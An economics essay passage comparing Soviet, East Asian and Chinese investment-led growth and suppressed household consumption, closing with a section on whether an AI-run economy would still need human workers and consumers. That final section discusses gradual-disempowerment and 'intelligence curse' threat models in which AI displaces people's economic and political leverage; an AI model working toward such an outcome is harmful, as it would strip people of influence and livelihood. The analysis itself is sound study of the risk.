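| Output per worker | 5.8% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Capital per worker | 7.4% | 5.4% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Productivity, if capital easily replaces labour | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% | −0.2% |
| Productivity, if it does not | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The third row is calculated from the growth equation with a at about 0.4. In the 1950s, capital accounted for 3.0 points of the 5.8% growth in output per worker, leaving 2.8 points for productivity. In the 1980s, capital accounted for 1.6 points, which was more than the total growth in output per worker, so by this estimate the Soviet economy had stopped becoming more efficient.

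In 1970 the economist Martin Weitzman offered the explanation behind the last row. He estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can take the place of labour. At zero, every machine needs its own operator, so an extra machine stands idle. The usual assumption is 1. Weitzman's estimate for the Soviet Union was 0.4, and his equation shows what this means when capital grows and the workforce does not:

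| Capital (start = 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output at an elasticity of 0.4 | 100 | 143 | 173 | 189 | 195 |
| Output at an elasticity of 1 | 100 | 156 | 242 | 378 | 588 |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.4, adding capital alone never quite doubles output, however much the country installs. Growth can therefore slow sharply even if productivity keeps rising at the same rate.

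Easterly and Fischer, in *The Soviet economic decline*, reached the same conclusion with data up to 1987 and estimated the elasticity at 0.37. But Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in their equation. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, explains that the equation let the level of technology jump at the start of each decade, when only its growth rate should have changed. Beare's correction raises the elasticity to 0.75, and technical progress then falls from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s. The margin of error is so wide that Beare thought one could infer almost nothing about the elasticity from the data.

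In *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008), Easterly and Fischer accepted Beare's criticism but still found a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labor with a modified model. Saul notes that productivity growth also declines strongly in that model. Weitzman's estimate of the elasticity may be right, but a low elasticity no longer explains the Soviet slowdown by itself.

### Allen's explanation

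Allen doubts that Soviet machines were unusually bad at replacing workers, and points to Japan, which raised its investment rate from 17% in 1950 to 38% in 1989, much as the Soviet Union did. Soviet output per head rose two and a half times over those years and Japan's more than nine times, so heavy investment did not have to end in stagnation.

He blames Soviet investment decisions instead. By about 1970 there were no more spare farm workers to move into new factories. Planners then spent heavily on old plants, although adding capacity to an old steelworks cost 55% more than building it on a new site. Between 1975 and 1985, the steel industry's capital grew by 55% and its workforce by 9%, but its output grew by only 10%. Coal mining moved towards Siberia as older fields ran down, and a 62% increase in capital yielded 4% more coal. Many Soviet mines would have lost money at world prices,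 but the government wanted to be self-sufficient. When capital grows this much faster than output, a statistician will estimate a low elasticity even if the cause is waste.

Popov disagrees and thinks the planners' mistake was spending too little on replacing worn-out equipment, because stopping a production line endangered the year's output target. The two accounts can be reconciled, since managers could spend "reconstruction" money on extra machines and keep the old ones running. Both describe factories with more machines than operators. By 1985, 12% of first-shift jobs were unfilled, up from 1% in 1960.

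Allen also argues that the arms race took engineers and scientists away from civilian industry. If this diversion caused the whole fall in productivity growth, growth in 1980–85 would have been about 4% a year without it, rather than 2%. He treats this as an upper limit. According to a passage quoted on the blog Nintil, Easterly and Fischer found that civilian research grew substantially between 1959 and 1984. This counts against Allen's argument unless that research became much less useful.

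### Krugman's comparison

Krugman argued that East Asia had grown in the same way as the Soviet Union, by mobilizing labour and capital. His main example was Singapore, whose economy grew by 8.5% a year between 1966 and 1990. The employed share of its population rose from 27% to 51%, and investment rose from 11% of output to more than 40%. In 1966 more than half of its workers had no formal education, and by 1990 two thirds had finished secondary school. None of these changes could happen again on the same scale, so he expected growth to slow.

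He relied mainly on the economist Alwyn Young. The table combines growth and investment figures from Young's *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1994) with the productivity estimates in *Is Asia's High Growth Era Over?*, from The National Interest. All growth rates are annual and cover 1966–90, or 1966–91 for Hong Kong.

| | Growth of GDP | Growth of GDP per worker | Investment share of GDP | Productivity growth |
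|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 8.5% | 4.0% | 11% in 1960, 47% in 1984 | about 0% |
| South Korea | 8.5% | 5.7% | 5% in the early 1950s, almost 40% in 1991 | 1.7% |
| Taiwan | 8.6% | 5.5% | 10% in the early 1950s, 27% in 1975 | 2.1% |
| Hong Kong | 7.3% | 4.7% | roughly constant | 2.3% |

Young concluded that productivity in these economies grew no faster than in many rich or Latin American countries. But part of the growth in inputs did not require households to consume less. Birth rates fell, so a larger share of the population was of working age, and more women took jobs.

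Other methods rank the economies differently. *Economic Growth in East Asia* reproduces a table by Jong-Il Kim and Lawrence Lau in which technical progress accounts for 23% of Singapore's growth, more than in South Korea (14%) or Taiwan (15%). In Japan it accounts for 46%.

### Hsieh's recalculation

Chang-Tai Hsieh checked Young's results using prices. All output ends up as income for workers or owners of capital, so if an economy becomes more efficient, wages or returns to capital must rise:

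productivity growth = a × growth of the return to capital + (1 − a) × growth of real wages

Suppose a is 0.5 and real wages grow by 4% a year. If the return to capital falls by 4% a year, productivity growth is zero, and workers have gained only because they have more machines. If the return stays constant, productivity grows by 2% a year.

According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Revised TFP growth for Singapore looks much better* (2012), Hsieh's 2002 paper found that Singapore's return to capital had stayed constant, even though the national accounts showed capital growing very fast. His estimate of Singapore's productivity growth was therefore more than 2 percentage points a year above the usual one. His estimate for Taiwan was 1 point higher than usual, and those for South Korea and Hong Kong were about the same. Taxes, subsidies and financial controls did not explain the gap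 for Singapore. If his returns are right, the national accounts probably overstate how much capital Singapore accumulated.

Young had replied to an earlier version in 1998, attributing the higher figures mostly to mistakes in method and choice of data. The result for Singapore depends on which interest rates and profits best represent what capital earned there, and economists can reasonably disagree about that. But even by Young's figures, productivity in the other three economies kept growing at an ordinary rate, unlike in the Soviet Union after 1970.

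### The forecast since 1994

Krugman expected East Asia to keep growing faster than the West for at least a decade, but more slowly than before, and he was right. Figures in RealClearWorld's *Myths of Asian Capitalism* (2015) imply that Singapore's economy grew about 8.4% a year between 1959 and 1990, and a little under 6% a year over the next 25 years. South Korean growth fell to about 3% a year in the 2010s.

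Japan had already slowed in the same way, from 8.9% a year in 1963–73 to 3.7% in 1973–92, even though its productivity had grown quickly. A slowdown therefore does not show that earlier growth came only from accumulation, because countries also slow down as they run out of foreign technology to copy.

Easterly and Fischer warned that other countries that had relied on accumulation might stagnate as the Soviet Union had, and the Asian financial crisis of 1997 briefly seemed to confirm this. South Korea's economy shrank by about 5% in 1998 but grew by more than 10% the next year. Yasuba (2001), in *Beyond Krugman's Myth of Asia's Miracle*, took Krugman to mean that the East Asian economies could not catch up with the West. Krugman had not quite said so, and the claim has proved wrong. Singapore's output per head is now above that of the United States, and Taiwan and South Korea have caught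 up with Japan when output per head is adjusted for price differences.

### Restraints on East Asian households

Singapore made its workers save through the Central Provident Fund, which the colonial government set up in 1955. The fund at first took 5% of wages from workers and another 5% from employers. By 1984 each side paid 25%, up to a wage ceiling. Workers could not freely withdraw the money until they were 55, but from 1968 they could use it to buy government-built flats. The fund lent most of the rest to the government.

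Singapore's Central Provident Fund forced workers to save, but like Keynes's deferred pay, it left them with a claim to the money. The flats they bought with these savings count as investment, which lowers Singapore's consumption share. Government budget surpluses and retained company profits also contributed to the country's high saving.

South Korea relied more on its banks, most of which the state controlled from the early 1960s to the early 1980s. Officials told them which industries to lend to, and little credit was left for families who wanted to buy a home or a car. In the mid-1970s interest on savings was below inflation, so savers subsidized the firms that borrowed their money. The government also kept out many foreign consumer goods, including cars until 1987, and police broke strikes.

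Taiwan also taxed its farmers much as Preobrazhensky had proposed for the Soviet Union. Until 1973 the state controlled the supply of fertilizer and made farmers pay for it in rice, at a rate that favoured the state.

Consumption fell substantially as a share of output but rose in absolute terms. The shares below are World Bank figures. The last column is calculated from these shares and Young's growth rates, assuming that consumer prices rose as fast as other prices.

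| | Household consumption share, 1965 | Share, 1990 | Output per head, end of Young's period (1966 = 1) | Implied consumption per head (1966 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 83% | 53% | about 5 | about 3.3 |
| Singapore | 80% | 45% | about 4.9 | about 2.7 |
| Hong Kong | 64% | 59% | about 4.2 | about 3.8 |

Real earnings in South Korean manufacturing rose by roughly 10% a year in the 1970s and 6% a year in the 1980s. In Singapore, where the government held back pay in the 1970s, they rose by about 3% a year in that decade and 5% a year in the next. Soviet industrial wages had fallen during the first five-year plans, so workers in East Asia had far better reasons to put up with a fall in household consumption's share of output.

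It is harder to say whether households would have consumed more under another policy. Hong Kong's government did little to restrain household consumption, which apparently grew faster than in Singapore, although output grew more slowly. But Hong Kong already had experienced manufacturers in the 1960s, and Singaporeans were saving to spend later, though many have yet to do so. Households in Singapore still consume only about a third of GDP, compared with two thirds in the United States, partly because foreign companies earn much of Singapore's income.

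### Selling to foreign buyers

Soviet machinery factories sold to the customers that planners assigned to them, and those customers had to take what the factories made. South Korean television factories had to find buyers in countries where people could choose Japanese sets instead, so televisions that broke down or cost too much went unsold.

The South Korean government used export sales to decide which firms got capital. In the late 1960s, exporters could borrow at about 6% a year, when an ordinary bank loan cost about 26%. A firm that missed its export target risked losing its cheap credit. Officials could use export receipts to judge whether a firm's televisions were good enough, whereas Soviet planners would have had to assess the quality themselves. A firm also could not win foreign buyers by making its televisions heavier, as a Soviet factory could do to meet an output target set by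 weight.

Foreign consumers decided a good deal of what South Korea produced, while South Korean households had much less influence. Firms exported colour televisions for several years before the government allowed domestic sales in August 1980. Hyundai charged less for its Pony car abroad than in South Korea, where buyers had no foreign cars to compare it with.

Trade also let East Asia avoid some of the Soviet Union's worst investments. Japan had little ore or coal, so it bought them wherever they were cheapest, while Soviet planners put money into Siberian mines.

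Export markets did not prevent every mistake, because foreign customers could reject a bad product but had no reason to care how much its maker had borrowed. In the 1970s South Korea pushed credit into steel, chemicals and heavy machinery faster than firms could find customers, and some plants stood half idle. The state rescued large companies, so they too had a soft budget constraint. Several of the most indebted, including the steelmaker Hanbo and the carmaker Kia, failed in 1997.

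South Korea needed export earnings to pay for oil and machines, and its sales abroad showed which factories were worth expanding. It was not relying on foreigners to absorb a surplus that its own households could not afford, since it imported more than it exported in almost every year before 1986.

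## China's low household consumption share, 1990s–2026

South Korean households still consumed 53% of GDP in 1990, after a quarter of a century of rapid growth. China also invested heavily and sold manufactures abroad, but its household consumption share fell much further and has since recovered only part of the loss:

| 1990s | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
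| about 45–50% | about 47% | 39.8% | 34.9% | 39.6% | 39.9% | 40.0% |

The figures for 2010, 2023 and 2024 come from CEIC's *China Private Consumption*, which uses official statistics. The 2005 figure comes from *China's Failed Rebalancing* by the economist Stephen Roach. For 2025, TrendForce's *China* (2026) puts household consumption at 56.1 trillion yuan, and the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* puts GDP at 140.2 trillion yuan. Roach suspected in 2026 that the share had fallen below its 2005 level, but these figures do not show that for 2025.

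Household consumption in China has averaged 38% of GDP since 2005, compared with 57% worldwide, according to *China's new Five-Year Plan will embrace industry* (2026) by Alexander Brown of MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. For the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, CSIS (2025) gives an average of 59% and Rhodium Group's *No Quick Fixes* (2024) gives 54%. The two OECD averages probably differ because they weight the United States differently.

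A low household consumption share does not prove that a country is suppressing consumption. In CEIC's table, the share is about 43% of GDP in Denmark and Norway, partly because their governments provide so many services. A high share can also be a bad sign, as in 1962, when China's reached a record high of 70.8% just after a famine, when investment had collapsed.

Real consumption, including the government's, grew 9.5-fold between 1995 and 2024, according to World Bank data in NationStat's *China Final consumption expenditure*. Per head, it grew roughly eightfold, or 7.5% a year. Household spending presumably grew somewhat less, because the government's share of the total increased.

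### Income and saving

The household consumption share is the product of two numbers:

household consumption / GDP = (household income / GDP) × (household consumption / household income)

Asia Society puts Chinese household income at 61% of GDP. Roach, in *How Should Chinese Consumers Rebalance?*, gives a household saving rate of about 35% of disposable income, compared with 7% in the OECD. Households therefore spend about 65% of their income, which is about 40% of GDP (0.61 × 0.65). The table changes the income share and the saving rate one at a time, using the 70% income share that Asia Society associates with genuine rebalancing.

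| | Household income share of GDP | Part of income spent | Household consumption share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China now | 61% | 65% | 40% |
| Higher income share | 70% | 65% | 46% |
| OECD saving rate | 61% | 93% | 57% |
| Both | 70% | 93% | 65% |

In this calculation, saving accounts for much more of the gap than low income does, but the two affect each other. Rich households save a larger share of their income than poor ones, so inequality raises the saving rate. Rhodium Group considers both low household income and inequality important. A larger state pension would raise household income and reduce the need to save.

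### How policy holds consumption down

For years the government capped interest on bank deposits, which let banks lend cheaply to state firms. A family with 100,000 yuan in the bank at 2%, when a free market would pay 4%, loses 2,000 yuan a year to the bank or its borrowers. Nicholas Lardy estimated that low deposit rates cost households about 4% of GDP in early 2008, when inflation was well above those rates. Asia Society still thinks that raising deposit rates would be the most effective way to increase consumption.

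The case for raising deposit rates is weaker now. Consumer prices did not rise in 2025, so even deposits paying 1% interest earned a positive real return. The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) considers real interest rates too high. Higher deposit rates would also lead some families to save more to earn the interest, while others could save less and still reach their savings goals.

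Chinese workers cannot form independent trade unions. *How China's Global Ambitions Short Changed Its Consumers and Domestic Economy* argues that holding wage growth below productivity growth transfers income from workers to producers, even when living standards rise. Roach puts labour's share of GDP at 51%, seven percentage points below the OECD average. Asia Society says China's wage share matches that of the United States and attributes low consumption to low income from assets instead. Whether China's wage share looks low therefore depends on how it is measured and which countries it is compared with.

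Household registration, or *hukou*, ties many public services to the place where a family is registered. About 200 million migrants live in cities without full access to local schools, health cover and pensions, so they have more reason to save. IMF staff estimate that giving urban status to half of them would raise the consumption share by 1.0 percentage point. Garcia-Macia (2026), also at the IMF, estimates only 0.6 points for all 200 million in *How China’s Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth*. The estimates are rough, and even the higher one explains little of the gap in consumption share between China and other countries.

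Pensions and health cover are limited, especially in the countryside. Brown puts social transfers, including health care and education, at about 13% of GDP, compared with 30% in the European Union. The pension scheme for farmers and informal workers paid a little over 200 yuan a month on average in the mid-2020s. Rural consumption per head in 2025 was almost 1,700 yuan a month, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Households' Income and Consumption Expenditure in 2025*. The IMF estimates that doubling rural pensions would cut the rural saving rate by 3.4 percentage points, at a cost of 0.6% of GDP a year. Doubling social spending in mostly rural regions would cost 1.0% of GDP and raise the national consumption share by 1.8 percentage points.

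Local governments control urban land and sell long leases on it to developers, using the money for roads, industrial parks and other projects. Families have saved for years to buy flats, and their repayments of mortgage principal also count as saving. The East is Read's *Wang Xiaolu’s alternative tally of who gets China’s national income* reports the economist Wang Xiaolu's estimate that the state's share of economic resources rose from 19% in 1998 to 41%, counting land transfers, debt and monetary expansion. That increase overstates what households lost, because a family that pays for land gets a home on it, and government borrowing does not reduce household income by the same amount. The funds that land sales added to government budgets fell from 2.4% of GDP in 2020 to 0.7% in 2025, according to the IMF, but the consumption share did not rise much.

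State firms have kept most of their profits. Between 1994 and 2007, firms owned by the central government paid it no dividends and could invest the money instead. Larger dividends would go to the finance ministry, so households would gain only if the government then cut their taxes or spent more on households. Retained profits are therefore linked less directly to household consumption than pensions are.

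The government also supports favoured industries with tax breaks, grants, and cheap credit and land. The IMF estimates the cost at about 4% of GDP in 2023, though it had to extrapolate from listed companies. State aid in the European Union was about 1.5% of GDP in 2022.

### Transfers, saving motives and measurement

The economist Michael Pettis sees most of these policies as transfers from households to producers. He and Matthew Klein argued in *Trade Wars Are Class Wars* (2020) that the Chinese government favours elites and big business over workers. In *Why Is It So Hard for China to Boost Domestic Demand?* (2024), Pettis finds Beijing's reluctance to change course understandable, because the transfers that hold back household income also make Chinese manufacturers competitive. Ending them would hurt exporters before higher consumer demand could make up for it.

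Other economists put more weight on why families save. Under the one-child policy, parents had fewer children to support them in old age and fewer to spend money on. Boys also came to outnumber girls, and parents saved for flats to help their sons compete for wives. Shang-Jin Wei and Xiaobo Zhang estimated in 2011 that this competition could account for about half of the rise in household saving between 1990 and 2007. Chinese officials told the IMF that saving will fall only slowly whatever the government does, because culture, demography and the country's stage of development are important influences on it.

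Saving has risen again recently, and these slow changes cannot explain why. Urban households now save close to 40% of their income, up from about 33% before the pandemic, according to Chatham House's *‘Structural divergence’ in China’s economy exposes a growing problem* (2026). For a family with an unchanged income, that means spending about a tenth less. Falling house prices and worries about jobs are more plausible causes.

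Pettis's account is stronger for the years before 2010, when the consumption share fell and deposit rates were often below inflation. But raising the household income share to 70% would still leave consumption at 46% of GDP, so transfers alone don't explain China's low consumption share.

A third group thinks the statistics understate consumption. The Jakarta Post's *The consensus on China's economy is strong and wrong* (2026) disputes the near-universal view that China short-changes its consumers, a view that relies heavily on the household consumption share.

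Housing is the main problem in measuring household consumption. Homeowners pay no rent, so statisticians estimate a rent for them and count it as consumption. Chinese statisticians have traditionally based this imputed rent on construction costs. If a flat cost 400,000 yuan to build and similar flats rent for 36,000 a year, an imputed rent of 3% of the building cost would add only 12,000 yuan to consumption. The accounts may also omit meals and cars that companies buy for their managers, and some spending by rich families.

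Zhang Jun and Zhu Tian argued in the 2010s that corrections of this kind would raise China's consumption rate by about 10 percentage points. The effect depends on how the accounts treat the missing consumption. If they record it as investment, reclassifying it would raise the present household share from 40% to 50%. If they omit it, adding it would also raise GDP, so the share would rise to 50/110, or about 45%.

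Official statisticians already make large upward corrections to the household survey data. The survey puts consumption at 29,476 yuan per head in 2025, or about 41 trillion yuan nationwide, while the national accounts figure is more than a third higher.

Counting public services that households receive free or nearly free would add perhaps another 6 percentage points to China's share. It would also raise other countries' shares, with larger increases in Europe. Under-measurement probably explains part of China's gap with the world average, but even a share of 50% would be low.

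### The property slump and the export surplus

House prices have fallen for more than five years. This has hurt confidence badly because, according to Business Day's *IMF urges China to make ‘brave choices’* (2025), about 70% of household wealth is in property. Many families also paid for flats that developers have not finished. By 2025, unsold new housing equalled about 30 months of sales.

The slump freed a large share of output for other uses. These figures, as percentages of GDP, come from the IMF's data:

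| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Housing investment | 12.3 | 6.1 |
| Other investment | 30.0 | 32.7 |
| Trade surplus in goods and services | 2.4 | 4.0 |

Housing investment fell by 6.2 percentage points of GDP. Other investment rose by 2.7 points and the trade surplus by 1.6, so household and government consumption together rose by only about 1.9. The government had supported new factories much more than household spending, and the factories needed buyers for their output.

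Many Chinese companies cut prices to find customers. Chinese officials call this excessive competition "involution" and have tried to restrain it. The average price of everything in GDP fell in 2023 and 2024, and by another 1.0% in 2025. Prices rose in other countries, so Chinese goods became cheaper abroad, and China's real exchange rate fell by about 14% after 2021.

In 2025 net exports contributed 1.6 percentage points of China's 5.0% growth, and the goods surplus reached a record $1.2 trillion. American tariffs on Chinese goods briefly exceeded 100% that April, before the two governments agreed to lower them. Chinese exporters replaced most of their lost American sales with sales to other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. But Brown reports that 52 of the world's 70 largest economies took steps in 2025 to protect some of their industries.

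### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–30, in March 2026. Xinhua's *China ramps up consumption push as policy priorities set through 2030* (2026) quotes the draft's aim to "achieve a notable increase in household consumption as a share of gross domestic product". The goal does not specify the size of the increase. Rebalancing towards consumption has been a stated aim since 2004.

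The government set aside 250 billion yuan in 2026 to subsidize people who replace old cars and appliances, and 100 billion for a fund to support domestic demand. It also extended subsidies on consumer loans. The 250 billion is less than 0.2% of GDP, compared with about 4% that goes to favoured industries. The IMF expects the trade-in scheme mainly to bring forward purchases people would have made later.

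Chinese officials argue that investment in technology will make workers more productive, which will raise wages and bring in more tax revenue to pay for better social services. The party leadership wants new products to create demand as well as respond to it. Officials told the IMF that social spending should depend on economic development and what the government can afford, and that jobs and higher incomes would do the most to raise consumption.

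State media say the strategy is working. Xinhua's *What China's new consumption trends say about its economy* (2026) reports that consumption supplied nearly half of growth in the first three quarters of 2026, and that households are moving from goods to services such as travel. People's Daily Online's *74.8%* (2026) attributes about three quarters of growth to domestic demand, which includes investment.

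Household and government consumption together made up about 57% of GDP in 2025, so they had to supply about 57% of growth to keep their share steady at constant prices. By official figures they supplied 52% in 2025 and less in 2026, so their share fell. The household share at current prices still rose slightly in 2025, presumably because consumer prices held up better than the prices of investment goods and exports.

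If domestic demand supplied 74.8% of growth, and consumption alone nearly half, investment must have supplied about a quarter. Yet The Straits Times' *China's economy misses forecasts with across-the-board slowdown* (2026) reports that official fixed-asset investment fell by 7.2% over the same nine months. The two measures differ, since investment in GDP excludes land purchases and includes unsold stock, but the gap is very wide. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy Rightsizing 2025 Looking Ahead to 2026* (2025) had already questioned the official account of a resilient domestic economy.

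Sales figures for 2026 were weak:

| | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Retail sales of goods and services, January–October | +2.5% |
| Services only, January–October | +4.9% |
| Consumer goods including catering, January–October | +1.0% |
| Consumer goods including catering, October | +0.4% |
| Fixed-asset investment, January–October | −8.1% |
| Property investment, January–October | −21.6% |

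The January–October sales figures are from Xinhua's *China's consumer market continues expansion, services gain traction* (2026), and the others are from The Straits Times. If household consumption grows by 2.5% in 2026 and GDP at current prices grows by 3.8%, as the IMF's January forecast implies, the household share will fall to about 39.5%. Retail sales are only a rough guide to household consumption, because they omit some services and include some purchases by firms and public bodies.

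Before the plan was adopted, Brown predicted that policy would keep favouring industry, because Xi Jinping believes this makes China more resilient in its rivalry with other powers. He doubts that highly automated industries will create many jobs for migrant workers. Trivium China's *Officials want stronger consumption, but without stronger policy support* (2025) likewise forecast modest welfare increases and no large debt-funded expansion. Asia Society sees more reason for change, because Chinese officials now also describe strong consumer demand as necessary for national security.

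Garcia-Macia estimates that the IMF's full set of recommendations would raise the household consumption share by about 4 points over five years. If GDP at current prices grows by 4% a year, household consumption would have to grow by 6% a year for the share to reach 44%. In Asia Society's most likely scenario, the share rises by more, from 41% to 46–48%, after only partial reforms. A rise that large is hard to believe given the sales figures for 2026.

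### Returns on investment and foreign buyers

Investment in China now yields less growth than it used to, as happened in the Soviet Union and East Asia. In 2010 China invested about 47% of GDP and grew by 10.6%, so each 100 yuan of investment accompanied about 23 yuan of extra output. The figure was about 13 yuan in 2025, and the IMF's forecasts imply 9 yuan in 2030. An ageing workforce explains some of the decline, but the IMF also estimates that industrial policy has lowered GDP by about 2% by steering labour and capital to the wrong firms. Total debt outside the financial sector rose from 272% of GDP in 2020 to 313% in 2025.

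The government can keep paying for unprofitable factories for a long time because China saves so much and the state controls the largest banks. Selling the factories' output is harder because, unlike South Korea before 1986, China needs foreigners to absorb a trade surplus. Net exports accounted for almost 40% of China's economic growth in the third quarter of 2026.

Chatham House notes that Chinese exports have grown faster than world imports since early 2023, raising China's market share. A country that supplies 15% of world imports would supply 26% after ten years if its exports grew by 10% a year and world imports by 4%. Its competitors abroad would lose sales to it and probably press their governments for protection. Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that rebalancing would become urgent once other countries were unable or unwilling to accommodate China's surplus.

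China's size makes this limit tighter than it was for South Korea or Taiwan. Its goods surplus in 2025 equalled about 1.2% of the combined GDP of all other countries. If China's economy keeps growing faster than theirs, a surplus that stays constant as a share of Chinese GDP will still rise as a share of theirs.

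## Whether an AI economy would need human consumers

China's factories can manage without much more spending by Chinese households only as long as foreigners buy their output. Many people expect automation to face a similar limit. They reason that if machines do the work, people lose their wages and firms lose their customers, so somebody will have to make sure people still have money. Mao cites a quip to Henry Ford by Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, that robots do not buy cars.

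Firms need customers, but no single firm depends on its own workers to buy what it sells. Suppose a carmaker pays a worker 100 a year and he spends 5 of it on the company's cars. A machine that does his job for 60 saves the company 40 and costs it at most 5 in sales. If every firm does the same, the customers disappear, although none of the firms wanted that. A government could tax the firms and hand out the money, as governments do in slumps, but people's incomes would then depend on political decisions rather than on firms' need for customers.

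Output also does not have to go to households. When g = 1 in Feldman's model, all new machines go into making more machines. Firms in an AI economy could likewise sell mainly to each other. It is harder to say whether anyone would keep investing in such an economy.

### The argument from precedent

The historical cases suggest an argument that AI could take the suppression of consumption much further:

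1. Output has grown for years while households' share of it fell.
2. The people who controlled investment decided what the economy produced.
3. They could cut consumption only so far, because they needed workers, soldiers and obedience.
4. AI could do the work, the fighting and the policing.
5. No economic consumption floor would then remain.

Mao relies mostly on the first and fourth steps. He thinks earlier investment booms ended because investment stopped yielding returns, and that people had kept those returns up until then. In his example, cars raised productivity in other industries mainly by letting people move around. He argues that if AI systems can invent things and spread the gains between industries, their "consumption" of chips and electricity can sustain growth in place of human consumption. Companies would then not need people as workers or buyers.

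Some historical evidence supports this explanation. Soviet productivity outside farming fell sharply when the government held down household consumption after 1928, although low consumption was probably not the main cause. Mao's account of cars also leaves out lorries, which raised productivity by moving goods.

Kulveit and colleagues concentrate on the third and fourth steps. For more than a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to workers, and this income is the main reason people can buy things. States have also needed people to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff government offices. Even dictators have to consider that police and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken all these kinds of dependence on people at once, even if nobody planned it. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to faster rivals, and AI systems are not subject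 to the payroll taxes and safety rules that make human workers more expensive.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich or become richer through shares or state payments, but almost all economic activity serves AI operations and people no longer influence its direction. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to get necessities in an economy that looks wealthy.

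In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten those organizations' hold on power. AI that replaces labour would remove the first reason. They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and have little reason to pay for schools.

They also argue that such an economy would produce whatever its owners want, which might be territory, a colony on Mars, private pleasure or protection for their own position. Much of the economy could then run in loops that never reach ordinary consumers. Human demand would still exist, but it would come from a few people.

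### The floor in numbers

A hypothetical economy has 50 people, each of whom needs 1 unit of output a year to live. The table shows what production requires as AI takes over the work and output grows.

| | Output 100, all 50 must work | Output 100, 5 must work | Output 1,000, 5 must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping the necessary workers alive | 50 (50% of output) | 5 (5%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Cost of keeping everyone alive | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) | 50 (5%) |
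| Output the rulers free by abandoning the rest | none | 45 (45%) | 45 (4.5%) |

In the first column, the rulers have to commit half of output to consumption or production falls. In the second, they have to commit only 5%, and could take another 45% for themselves by letting 45 people starve. North Korea's government was in roughly this position in the 1990s, when it lost little output as idle factory workers in the northeast went hungry. The third column is more hopeful in one way, since feeding everyone takes only a twentieth of output, but the rulers no longer need to do so to maintain production.

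The example covers only workers. If the rulers also need 10 soldiers, they must feed 15 people, and they may have to feed the soldiers' families as well. People can also win concessions by striking if the government needs their work, as Polish shipyard workers did. The 45 people in the last column have no work, so they cannot strike.

The example also keeps the cost of survival fixed at 1. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI firms could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If that made necessities ten times as expensive relative to other output, feeding everyone would cost 500 in the third column, which is again half of output. Whether people become cheap to support therefore depends on the price of food and energy as well as on total output.

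### Scarce labour and the return on machines

The first premise is true of several countries, but these precedents show only that household consumption can fall a long way as a share of GDP, while the argument needs household demand to be able to disappear. China's household consumption share fell no lower than about 35% of GDP. No large economy is known to have grown for decades with a share of 5%, and in East Asia consumption per head rose throughout.

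Growth from investment also slowed, because each new machine added less output once there were too few workers to run it. AI might remove this cause of diminishing returns. Suppose one machine and one operator produce 10 units a year. In a country with 100 workers, the 101st machine adds nothing. If the country can build an AI operator for the same price as a machine, each additional machine and AI operator together add 10 units a year. The return on capital falls by half, because the country must buy an operator with each machine, but it stays at that level however much the country builds.

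Growth in this example could still stop if the return were too low to cover wear and tear, or if land, ore or electricity ran short. Labour could also run short, because building machines to replace workers still takes many workers. The American investment boom of 2026 ran into limits of this kind. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that businesses in several parts of the country could not find construction workers. Computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter.

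### Who would direct an AI economy

The second premise fits the Soviet Union, where planners could order a rolling mill built whether or not anyone wanted its output. An owner of an AI company normally has to raise money from investors who expect a return. That return can come from selling to other firms, but those firms also need a reason to buy.

A state could take over AI companies and set their goals. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that central control tends to stifle new technology. Planners can manage production they understand, but they lack the scattered knowledge needed to explore something unfamiliar. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, yet its planned electronics centre at Zelenograd could not match Silicon Valley. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, but about two thirds of Japanese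 research went into improving production processes, and Japan fell behind when the technological frontier moved to software. Frey sees a similar problem in China today, where officials' pursuit of high patent counts has produced a large number of filings of little value.

If Frey is right, economies will grow more slowly under rulers who seize control of AI to serve their own ends. That is a reason to doubt that a centrally run AI economy could last, especially if it has rivals. But his evidence comes from economies in which people did the inventing. A ruler with millions of AI researchers could perhaps let them try different approaches without giving any human rival money or independence. Frey's objection also has little bearing on the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which competing firms drift away from human needs with nobody in charge.

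Foreign trade weakens the precedents further. South Korea and China produced a lot that their own households did not buy, but much of it went to households abroad. As Mao points out, net exports cancel out worldwide, so if every country automated in the same way, none could rely on foreign households to buy what its own could not. Demand could then come only from investment, governments and the owners' own spending. Stalin's Soviet Union is the closer precedent in this respect because it built mainly for its own use, and its productivity record was much worse than South Korea's.

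### Owners who need a middle class

Some owners would lose money if ordinary customers disappeared. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) works out which ones in a model where the owners of modern factories control policy.

Consumers in this model buy one unit of each good in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. An old technology, open to everyone, makes a unit of any good for *c*<sub>O</sub>. A modern technology costs only *c*<sub>N</sub> per unit but also needs a staff of skilled workers, so it is profitable only for goods with many buyers. Each owner of a modern technology charges *c*<sub>O</sub>, just low enough to keep the old producers out.

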